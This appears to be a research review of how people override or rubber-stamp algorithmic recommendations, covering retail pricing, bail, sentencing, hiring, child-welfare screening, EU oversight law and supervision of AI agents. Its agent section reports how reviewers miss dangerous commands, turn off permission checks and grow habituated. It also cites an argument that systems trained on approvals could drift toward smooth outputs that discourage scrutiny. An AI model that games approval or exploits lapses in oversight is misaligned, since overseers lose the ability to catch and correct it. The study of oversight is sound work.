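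Before the tool arrived, managers cut prices when the remaining stock wouldn't sell out by the end of the sales at the current pace. This rule can lose revenue, because with 100 shirts left, selling 60 at €20 brings in €1,200, but selling all 100 at €10 brings in €1,000. Managers seem to have kept the rule in mind after the tool arrived. In countries where Zara runs its own stores, they were 0.9 percentage points more likely to depart from the tool's price for each extra week the stock would last. The tool's screen may have encouraged this, since it still displayed the stock figures from the old reports.

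Workload also affected how often managers overrode the tool, but in opposite directions in the two groups of countries. Zara's managers set prices for groups of products, and could save work by merging two groups at one price. In the own-store countries, each additional price to set within a product line made managers 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the tool, apparently because they simplified the task by merging groups. In the franchise countries, it made them about 1.5 points less likely, although the evidence for this is weaker. These managers apparently left the extra decisions to the tool.

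The managers' incentives were proportional to revenue, which the tool also maximised, so badly designed pay can't easily explain these overrides. Zara therefore tried changing the screen in 2011 to show managers how much revenue they had earned relative to the value of their initial stock, but this had no clear effect. In 2012, it added the figure for the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in own-store countries.

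Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. The own-store managers had asked for some of the changes and may have responded to them too. Adherence rose most, by 15.3 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the tool least, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Some movement of this kind would be expected even without a new screen, because unusually high and low figures tend to be closer to average the next time. Revenue also improved over the period, but the data don't show that the new screen caused it.

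These records show when managers departed from the tool, but not how each departure affected profit. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca treat the tool's prices as the best available, and the pilot gives some support for this. But Zalando's managers also discounted more than their algorithm recommended, and about half of their overrides made the company a good deal of money.

The summary *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that discretion can harm performance when stakeholder pressure and misaligned incentives influence decisions. In the parts experiments, a merchant who relies on suppliers for information might also find it awkward to drop those suppliers' products, though neither experiment tested this. A firm could check by comparing overrides on products from a merchant's closest suppliers with overrides on other products.

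### Overrides that point to a fault in the system

Some managers override a system because it leaves out a cost they face, as the supermarket managers did when they moved orders off peak days to spread the handling work. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* found that such changes depended on factors such as case size relative to a product's average sales, shelf space and how uncertain demand was. These are sensible reasons, since a case of 24 tins won't fit on the shelf in a store that has room for ten and sells three a week.

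Changes in timing aren't always so sensible. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a summary of another field experiment, describes store managers who kept postponing orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none. This looks much like what the supermarket managers did, so a firm can tell the two apart only by checking whether the change saves work or reduces stock.

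Sun, Zhang and colleagues studied Alibaba warehouses where an algorithm tells workers which items to pack in which box (*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, 2022). Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, typically by taking a larger box, which increased packing time and the cost of materials.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why workers departed from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes workers knew something the algorithm didn't and had a better solution. At other times the instructions were too complicated. For example, an algorithm might find an arrangement that just fits eight items into a small box, but a worker who can't reproduce it after trying for a minute will use a bigger one.

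The researchers then changed the algorithm to allow for these departures, and randomly assigned orders to the old version or the new one. Workers switched to a larger box for 23.8 percent of the targeted packages under the new version, compared with 29.5 percent under the old one, and average packing time was 4.5 percent lower. Both effects are modest, but the firm achieved them by learning from workers' overrides, without restricting them.

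Salespeople's past decisions can be useful in the same way. Huelden and colleagues report that Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) built an automated copy of a firm's salespeople from the prices they had previously set for business customers. In a field experiment, the copy's recommendations increased profit. This is probably because it applied each person's usual judgment consistently, without the variation that a busy day can cause.

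But there is nothing useful to learn from some overrides. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner studied managers who received an algorithm's recommendations for hotel room prices. They concluded, according to Huelden and colleagues, that managers may have private information, or think they do, but don't necessarily set better prices than the algorithm. Deciding also takes managers time and effort. The study used ordinary company records instead of an experiment, so it has the problem of unusual cases described at the start of this section.

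### Failures too rare for an experiment

None of these experiments measured how well managers stop a serious failure. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention two that have happened. In one, pricing software followed competitors' prices until a textbook cost $23 million. In the other, a fault priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000.

Suppose ordinary overrides cost a retailer €10,000 a week in profit, or about €1.56 million over three years. Suppose also that once every three years its software makes an error that would cost €4 million if nobody stepped in. If managers would catch that error half the time, letting them intervene saves an average of €2 million over the same period, so it is worth allowing. But a two-week experiment has only about a 1 in 78 chance of including the error, so it will almost certainly show that overrides lose money.

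The calculation depends on how often managers would catch the error, which a firm can't infer from how well they choose discounts or forecast demand for new parts.

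## Human review of decisions about people

Retailers can measure the effect of overrides by blocking some of them at random and comparing the financial results. Courts, employers and child-protection offices can rarely do this. People disagree about what a prison sentence is for, so they also disagree about which overrides are mistakes. Nobody finds out whether a defendant in jail would have stayed out of trouble if released, or whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. Judges are therefore more likely to learn of a mistake when they release someone dangerous than when they detain someone harmless.

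### Bail judges and the people they detain

Bail decisions have the clearest goal. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. Under the law there, bail judges should release most defendants before trial and may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on each of these two risks by adding up points for factors such as age and criminal record. It recommends detaining anyone who scores 6 for new crime, which happens in about 16 percent of cases.

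Judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release. To find out whether this helped, the researchers needed to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had decided alone. But judges had jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released, so the researchers couldn't observe whether those people would have missed court or committed a new crime. If they had relied only on best-case and worst-case assumptions about these people, they could have concluded only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

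They got around this by relying on the city's more or less random assignment of judges to cases. Each judge therefore saw similar defendants, but some judges released more of them than others. Suppose 80 percent of all defendants score at or below some cut-off. An algorithm with that cut-off would release everyone in this group, which no judge does. The table shows, with invented numbers, how three judges treated the group.

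| | Share of the group released | Misconduct among those released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First judge | 80% | 16% |
| Second judge | 90% | 18% |
| Third judge | 95% | 19% |
| Algorithm | 100% | 20% (estimated) |

Misconduct rises by two percentage points for every ten-point increase in the release rate, so it should reach 20 percent if everyone in the group goes free. If a judge also releases 80 percent of all her defendants but chooses them herself, and 22 percent of those released commit misconduct, her choices are two points worse than the algorithm's. The comparison doesn't penalize her for being strict or lenient, because the algorithm releases the same number of people.

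On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. These results depend on extending a trend to a release rate that few judges reach, but many judges came close to it, and other ways of extending the trend gave similar results. The results were also similar when misconduct included only missed court dates, only new crimes, or only violent crimes.

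### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data. Angelova and colleagues therefore think the judges differed in how they used private information. The judges generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report that includes facts the algorithm ignores, such as the details of the charge, where the defendant lives, and any concerns a court officer noted.

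The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the officer's list of aggravating factors, which predicts more. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release, they also detained many more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, they put far more weight than the better judges did on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay. Many judges seem to have treated weak clues as what Meehl called broken legs, facts decisive enough to justify overriding a forecast.

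The researchers could estimate how many good judges there were, but most of the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show who they were. A court that wanted to let only the best judges override the algorithm therefore could not reliably identify them from these results. The better judges were similar to the rest in politics, demographics and years of experience. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but there were only about six of them (10 percent of 62), which is too few to base a hiring policy on.

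### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers have the same problem with unseen outcomes. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) dealt with it by comparing managers who overrule a hiring test more often with those who do so less often. The managers who overrule it more often should end up with better workers if they do so only when they know something good about a candidate, and with worse workers if they do so out of favouritism or misplaced confidence.

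The researchers studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and encouraged but did not require managers to use it. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25 percent longer. This matters because the typical worker leaves after 99 days and spends the first few weeks in paid training.

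After that, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants. For each person hired, the researchers counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who went without a job. Suppose ten greens and five yellows apply, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. Seven greens went without a job while the yellow was hired, which makes seven exceptions. The most she could have made with four hires is 40, by hiring four yellows, so her exception rate is 7/40, or 17.5 percent. The average rate was 22 percent.

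Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner, even compared with other managers at the same location. In the firms that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hires a yellow applicant because every green one turned her down looks as though she overruled the test. Workers may also be quick to leave a workplace that good applicants avoid. Hoffman and colleagues took several steps to limit this problem, but the firms did not assign discretion at random. The result also applies to managers as a group, so some of them may have made good exceptions, as some of the bail judges did.

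### Sentences with more than one aim

The law in the bail study requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge sentencing someone may also consider how much punishment the person deserves, which an accurate prediction of reoffending doesn't determine.

In 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who had no violent record. It recommended that roughly the lowest-risk quarter get probation or another alternative to prison or jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just on either side of the cut-off, who were almost equally risky. Those who narrowly got the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The score influenced judges, but they followed only 44 percent of the recommendations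 for an alternative.

Total imprisonment didn't change, because judges became harsher with people who had no such recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac found no solid evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

Judges' treatment of young people helps to explain this. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's risk score, while five or more earlier spells in an adult jail or prison added only nine. Young people do reoffend more, but courts have long considered them less to blame for their crimes. Judges often spared them prison despite their scores. After courts began using the tool, the chance of imprisonment for people under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older people, but it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

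Many of these lenient sentences are errors if the only goal is to prevent crime, but not if one thinks a 20-year-old deserves another chance, and data on reoffending can't settle that disagreement. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) calculate that strictly following the recommendations would have incarcerated fewer people but lengthened sentences for the young. They also suspect that earlier researchers mistook leniency towards young people for bad prediction. Such leniency probably doesn't explain the bail results, since Angelova and colleagues found similar results within separate age groups.

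Some overrides in Virginia did not come from a considered view about young people. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey in which 29 percent of the state's judges said they were very familiar with the risk tool they used, and 22 percent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it.

### Who takes the blame

Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they suffer more for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who wouldn't have. An algorithm can change this by giving judges a score to cite if a defendant they release reoffends. Virginia introduced a second score, for sex offenders, which could only raise the top of the recommended sentence range. Sentences for rape then became about 24 percent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges felt safer being lenient with low-scoring defendants because they could use the score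 to defend their decisions. The judges may also have concluded that these defendants were less dangerous than they had thought, but the score only ranked defendants and didn't estimate their probability of reoffending.

The economist Albright studied bail decisions using a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), the recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same, so the judges weren't simply responding to new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability for a mistake. It may also show judges how much risk the system's designers consider acceptable.

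Closer public attention doesn't seem to improve how judges use algorithmic recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before a competitive election in which they were standing. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. An agency that saw only the rising rate of agreement might have thought its judges were making better use of the algorithm.

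### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

Bail and hiring records show how people handle a working algorithm. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault in a risk-scoring tool gave researchers a rare chance to see how people handle a malfunctioning one. Workers at the county's hotline listen to reports of child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In 2016, the county gave them a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 using hundreds of items in county records. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the tool marked the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

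The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, often using zero in place of the recorded value. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

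Workers used the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after it arrived, but chose more of the high-risk ones afterwards. They also often departed from the score when it was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15 percent of the other investigations in that range.

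Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all reports marked as mandatory and 57 percent of those marked only because of the fault. Some of the latter may have deserved investigation, since a report can fall just short of the mandatory level and still be worrying. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research from Maryland, where human errors had put the wrong sentence in some recommendations to judges. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. How well people catch errors may therefore depend on the direction of the error and what they fear most.

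Unlike the students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, who had no evidence beyond what the model used, the hotline workers heard the call, could open the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who started after the tool was introduced would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who have never run the plant by hand.

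The workers may not have realised that any score was wrong. The fault affected the tool's inputs but not the records, so a worker who read the records and formed her own view would usually have landed closer to the true score without suspecting a fault. That is enough to protect the child in that case, but it doesn't get the tool repaired, and the next worker will face the same fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, though they might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

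### Two scores for one applicant

In their admissions experiment, Lee and colleagues tested whether arbitrary differences between two models' scores affected who got in. They trained one model on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years, and the models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. They then randomly chose which model's scores the officers saw.

Showing the higher of the two scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be luck. Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out an effect of much more than one point. The experiment makes a large effect unlikely, but even a one-point effect would matter to applicants. Only about 4 percent of them were admitted, so being randomly assigned the higher score would increase an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

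The officers used the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and no score led automatically to an offer or a rejection. In Virginia, the score triggered a recommendation at a fixed cut-off, and almost identical people got different sentences depending on which side of the cut-off they fell on. Arbitrary differences therefore seem more likely to affect people's lives when a system turns its score into a recommended action. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two settings differ in many other ways.

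People can often agree with a score without being influenced by it. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial risk score, followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time. But in a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues, described by Lee and colleagues, giving judges this score had little overall effect on their decisions. The judges would apparently have made most of the same decisions without it.

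### Whose cases get the exceptions

Reviewers can also treat people unequally when the algorithm doesn't. Suppose it recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants with the same scores, and judges override the recommendation for 30 of the Black defendants and 10 of the white defendants. The judges agree with the algorithm in 80 percent of cases, but they create a 20-percentage-point gap in release rates between the two groups.

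According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Kentucky judges ignored an algorithmic tool's recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool was part of a reform meant to make bail fairer, but it widened the racial gap and didn't increase the number of people released. Differences between counties also contributed to the gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, so people there benefited disproportionately from leniency.

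Green and Chen (2019) found a similar problem in an experiment with ordinary people. Participants who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the score alone. The scores also led them to predict higher risks for Black defendants and lower risks for white ones.

At the Allegheny hotline, by contrast, the workers' discretion reduced racial disparity. Lee and colleagues cite research by Cheng and others, who found that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percent between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that the workers reduced it to 9 percent. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence. An agency can therefore find out whether discretion is making its decisions fairer only by checking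 overrides separately for each group.

### What the law requires

Courts and lawmakers often consider an algorithm acceptable because people can override it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes two American cases about risk scores in sentencing, *Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010) and *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). Both state supreme courts allowed the scores because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. The Wisconsin court did so while acknowledging that COMPAS, the commercial risk score in that case, was imperfect.

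Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

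Under guidance from European data protection authorities, an organization can't avoid the EU's limits on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by adding a token human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan.

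Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used in hiring, education and the courts. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

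None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Meanwhile, an employer in the EU that screens applicants by algorithm must still comply with Article 22.

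Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that reviewers must catch. Parasuraman and Manzey's findings suggest that making people aware of automation bias does little to prevent it. Even if a firm briefs its reviewers carefully and gives them a working override button, they might still miss most errors.

### Green's objection

Green argues that rules of this kind have two flaws. First, they depend on people to judge how accurate an algorithm is and to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones, and people are mostly bad at both. Second, if people can't provide the protection the rules are meant to ensure, the rules make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm while giving the public a false sense of security. They also shift the blame, because when a judge follows a bad score, the agency that bought the algorithm and the company that sold it can both say that the decision was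 the judge's.

Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate before adopting it, and to produce evidence that people can do the oversight the agency proposes. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

The bail study supports the first part of his argument, since most judges couldn't tell which recommendations to override. But these judges did harm by intervening too readily in ordinary cases, which isn't the failure that oversight rules are mainly meant to prevent. The study doesn't show what the same judges would do about a serious fault.

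The hotline study is the best evidence against a general claim that people can't catch an algorithm's faults. It is also compatible with Green's proposal, because it suggests what an agency should have to demonstrate. The hotline workers had their own source of evidence, time to look at it and experience of deciding without a score. An agency whose reviewers see only the score and a confirm button can't cite Allegheny County as proof that its own arrangement works.

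### Review as a right to a hearing

Oversight rules may have purposes besides accuracy. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that people may consider a human decision more legitimate than an automated one, and may want someone to look at their case individually. A person can also correct errors in the data and allow for unusual facts. These reasons apply even where the algorithm is more accurate on average. A defendant can ask a judge to explain a decision, and voters or a higher court can hold the judge responsible for it.

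Green's objection is weaker against appeals than against routine review, because the reviewer's task is easier. In the earlier example, the reviewer reads 1,000 decisions, of which ten are wrong. Suppose she hears only appeals, and that half of the people with a wrong decision appeal, along with 2 percent of everyone else. She now has about 25 cases, of which five are wrong. That is one in five, compared with one in 100 when she read everything. The people who appeal also bring private information, such as proof that a conviction on their record belongs to somebody else.

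Appeals still miss half of the errors in this example, and they correct only errors that hurt the person who can complain. A child left in danger because of a low score can't appeal, and a violent defendant won't object to his own release. Many people also don't know that an algorithm was used in their case.

The hearing also has to give the defendant individual attention. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. Defendants appeared by video link from the jail, and judges usually asked them no questions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* also cites Dhami and Ayton (2001), who found that a simple decision tree with only a few cues could reproduce British bail decisions. If a judge uses only three or four facts, the decision isn't much more individualized than an algorithm's.

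## Approving the plans of AI agents

The user of an AI agent often has to approve a series of actions, whereas a judge who reads a risk score has only one output to accept or reject. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages.

Suppose a grocer asks an agent to prepare its stores for a street fair. The agent proposes to look up the date, raise the forecasts for nearby stores, order the stock, book an extra van and email the store managers. The organiser's website gives the date as 7/6, meaning 7 June, but the agent reads it as 6 July. The later steps contain no other mistakes, but they all prepare for the wrong weekend. A manager who checks the van booking finds nothing wrong, because it matches the orders.

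Longer plans also have more steps that can go wrong. If each step has a 98 percent chance of being right and nothing corrects errors along the way, a five-step plan is entirely right 90 percent of the time and a 50-step plan 36 percent.

A grocer who adjusts a forecast can change it back, but some actions an AI agent takes, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and estimated that 0.8 percent were irreversible. If such actions were spread randomly across tasks, 55 percent of tasks with 100 actions would include at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so the true share is likely to be lower.

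The reviewer also has no plan of her own to compare with the agent's. The tomato planner could compare the software's 100 tins with her own guess of 150, but a manager reviewing the plan for the fair would have to write a second plan, which would use up much of the time the agent saves. She can judge whether the plan looks reasonable, but a plan can look reasonable and still be for the wrong weekend.

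### Four chances to step in

Suppose the agent needs 60 actions and half an hour to prepare for the fair. The table gives invented but plausible times for each way of supervising it.

| How the manager steps in | Her time | What she can catch | What she can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edits the plan before the start | 3 minutes | The wrong date, or a missing step | An order that the agent later enters as 210 cases instead of 21 |
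| Approves each action | 10 minutes, spread over the half hour | The 210 cases | The wrong date, because all the actions agree with it |
| Watches and interrupts | Up to 30 minutes | An agent that is stuck or doing something she didn't ask for | Whatever happens while she looks away |
| Reviews the finished work | 5 minutes | Any mistake that shows in the result | The chance to stop the emails, and perhaps the orders |

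### Editing plans and approving steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan editing and step-by-step approval with 248 people. Each person used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could approve or change each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The table shows the percentage of people in each group who got the right result.

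| Task | Neither | Approve actions | Edit plan | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two currency exchanges | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| TV repair booking | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Alarms | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Flights | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

The differences between the averages could be chance, but some of the differences on single tasks are better supported. In the currency task, the agent's plan put both exchanges into one step. The software could carry out only one action per step, so the second exchange happened only if someone split the step, which a few people did. The plan for the alarms was correct from the start, and people who could edit it made it worse. The plan for the trip to Japan was also correct, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the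 request. Approving each action helped people catch this, though more than three-quarters of them still got the wrong trip.

These people read what they were approving. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could change actions did so. They also found the work more demanding and had less confidence in the stage they had worked on. The group that did both took so long that the researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the planned 30, but their results were only two percentage points better than those of people who let the agent run alone.

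Neither kind of involvement made people better at knowing when to trust the agent. Three of the plans were good and three were flawed. Averaged across tasks, about 87 percent of the people who couldn't edit the plans trusted the good ones, and about the same share trusted the flawed ones.

Some of this trust was more reasonable than it looks. He and colleagues counted any trust in a flawed plan as misplaced, but the flawed plan for the credit card payment led to the right result 78 percent of the time when the agent ran alone. The currency plan is a clearer case of misplaced trust. It never worked unedited, yet 80 to 89 percent of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it. The plan made sense when read as plain English, and to see the flaw, a person had to remember from the tutorial how the software turned steps into actions.

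Even when the plan was high-quality, the agent failed about a third of the time, nearly always because it got a detail wrong or couldn't produce a valid action. He and colleagues suggest showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step of the plan, so that people can see what they are approving. Their agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model in 2025. Newer agents should make fewer of these mistakes, which would change the success rates in the table but wouldn't necessarily make people better at spotting plausible but wrong plans.

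### Ninety-seven percent approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how people responded to Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, while doing their own work. Users approved 97 percent of its requests for permission to take a single action, but rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented.

One likely reason for the gap is that a plan comes up once and sets the direction of the work, while a permission request interrupts the work and is usually for something harmless. Anthropic doesn't report why people rejected plans. Many may have wanted a different approach, so 39 percent is not a rate of errors caught. As with RisCanvi's users in Catalonia, 97 percent approval doesn't prove neglect.

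In an experiment described in the same article, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check built by Anthropic blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent).

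The testers added very little to the automated check, catching only six of the 116 commands that it missed (5%). They caught a larger share of the commands that the check caught (137 of 937, or 15%), which suggests that some of the same commands were hard for both to catch.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with the automated check. The experiment may make people look worse than they are, because the testers had none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 requests may have been fast clickers from the start, which would partly explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent. The article gives no figure for how many safe commands the check would have blocked in this test. Still, 13.6 percent is so low that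 these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests bypassed, and 62 percent of users have at some time bypassed them or turned off those for system commands. A firm that requires approval for every action may therefore have less oversight than one that requires it only for risky actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

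### Does overseeing wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people will get worse at supervising agents the longer they do it. The user of an agent must finish a job, judge whether each action is safe, and keep track of a plan whose details are scattered over long logs. Tired users begin to approve by habit, and the loss of practice that Bainbridge described leaves them less able to judge the next plan.

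Training could then make the problem worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the system did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, systems trained on their approvals will produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which give the next user even less reason to look closely.

The parts of this argument rest on different kinds of evidence:

- For habitual approval, there are data from agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Anthropic's experiment also fits, though it can't separate tiredness from habit.
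- For the loss of skill, most of the evidence comes from other systems. The paper cites an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and an experiment on people who wrote essays with a language model. It also draws on Bainbridge's argument from 1983 and on research from 1995 about operators who lose touch with an automated process.
- For the effect on training, there is an argument but no direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop.

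The two kinds of decline call for different remedies. Someone who approves a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones might refuse it after a break, but a break won't help a programmer who no longer understands the code. To show that supervising agents causes the second kind of decline, researchers would have to test the same people's ability to find errors before and after months of supervising them, and compare the results with those of people who kept doing the work by hand.

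Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the plan is under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect adapting to be hard, but they don't show that people are failing to adapt.

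### Approving more and interrupting more

Some evidence suggests that people do adapt. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop checking every action and instead watch for when they need to step in.

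Experienced users interrupt more often, but they may not intervene more overall. A new user can also stop an action by refusing permission, while someone who has turned off permission requests can only interrupt. Suppose a new user gets 200 requests in 100 turns, refuses 3 percent of them and interrupts five times, for a total of 11 interventions. An experienced user who gets no requests and interrupts nine times in 100 turns has intervened less, although her interruption rate is nearly twice as high. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which leave more time for something to go wrong in each turn. And people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the beginning.

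By Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent, and because they had enough help to continue alone in 7 percent. Many of these interruptions are useful, but the categories don't distinguish users who add private information from those who catch a dangerous error.

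Anthropic's internal figures are slightly more consistent with well-placed trust. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the employees went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes, in which case the employees were right to intervene less.

Whether people can supervise an agent by interrupting it depends on how long it runs. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. In early 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. The agent can help by pausing to ask questions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and a specific question is easier to answer well than a request for approval. But an agent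 that misreads 7/6 as 6 July won't ask about the date if it hasn't noticed the ambiguity.

### Reviewing the work afterwards

Programmers can review an agent's finished work before it takes effect. The agent submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal that reviewers can approve, comment on or send back for changes. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months in 2025, writing 11,429 reviews in total.

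The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last. They also asked for changes half as often, and their comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28 percent became less so. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone.

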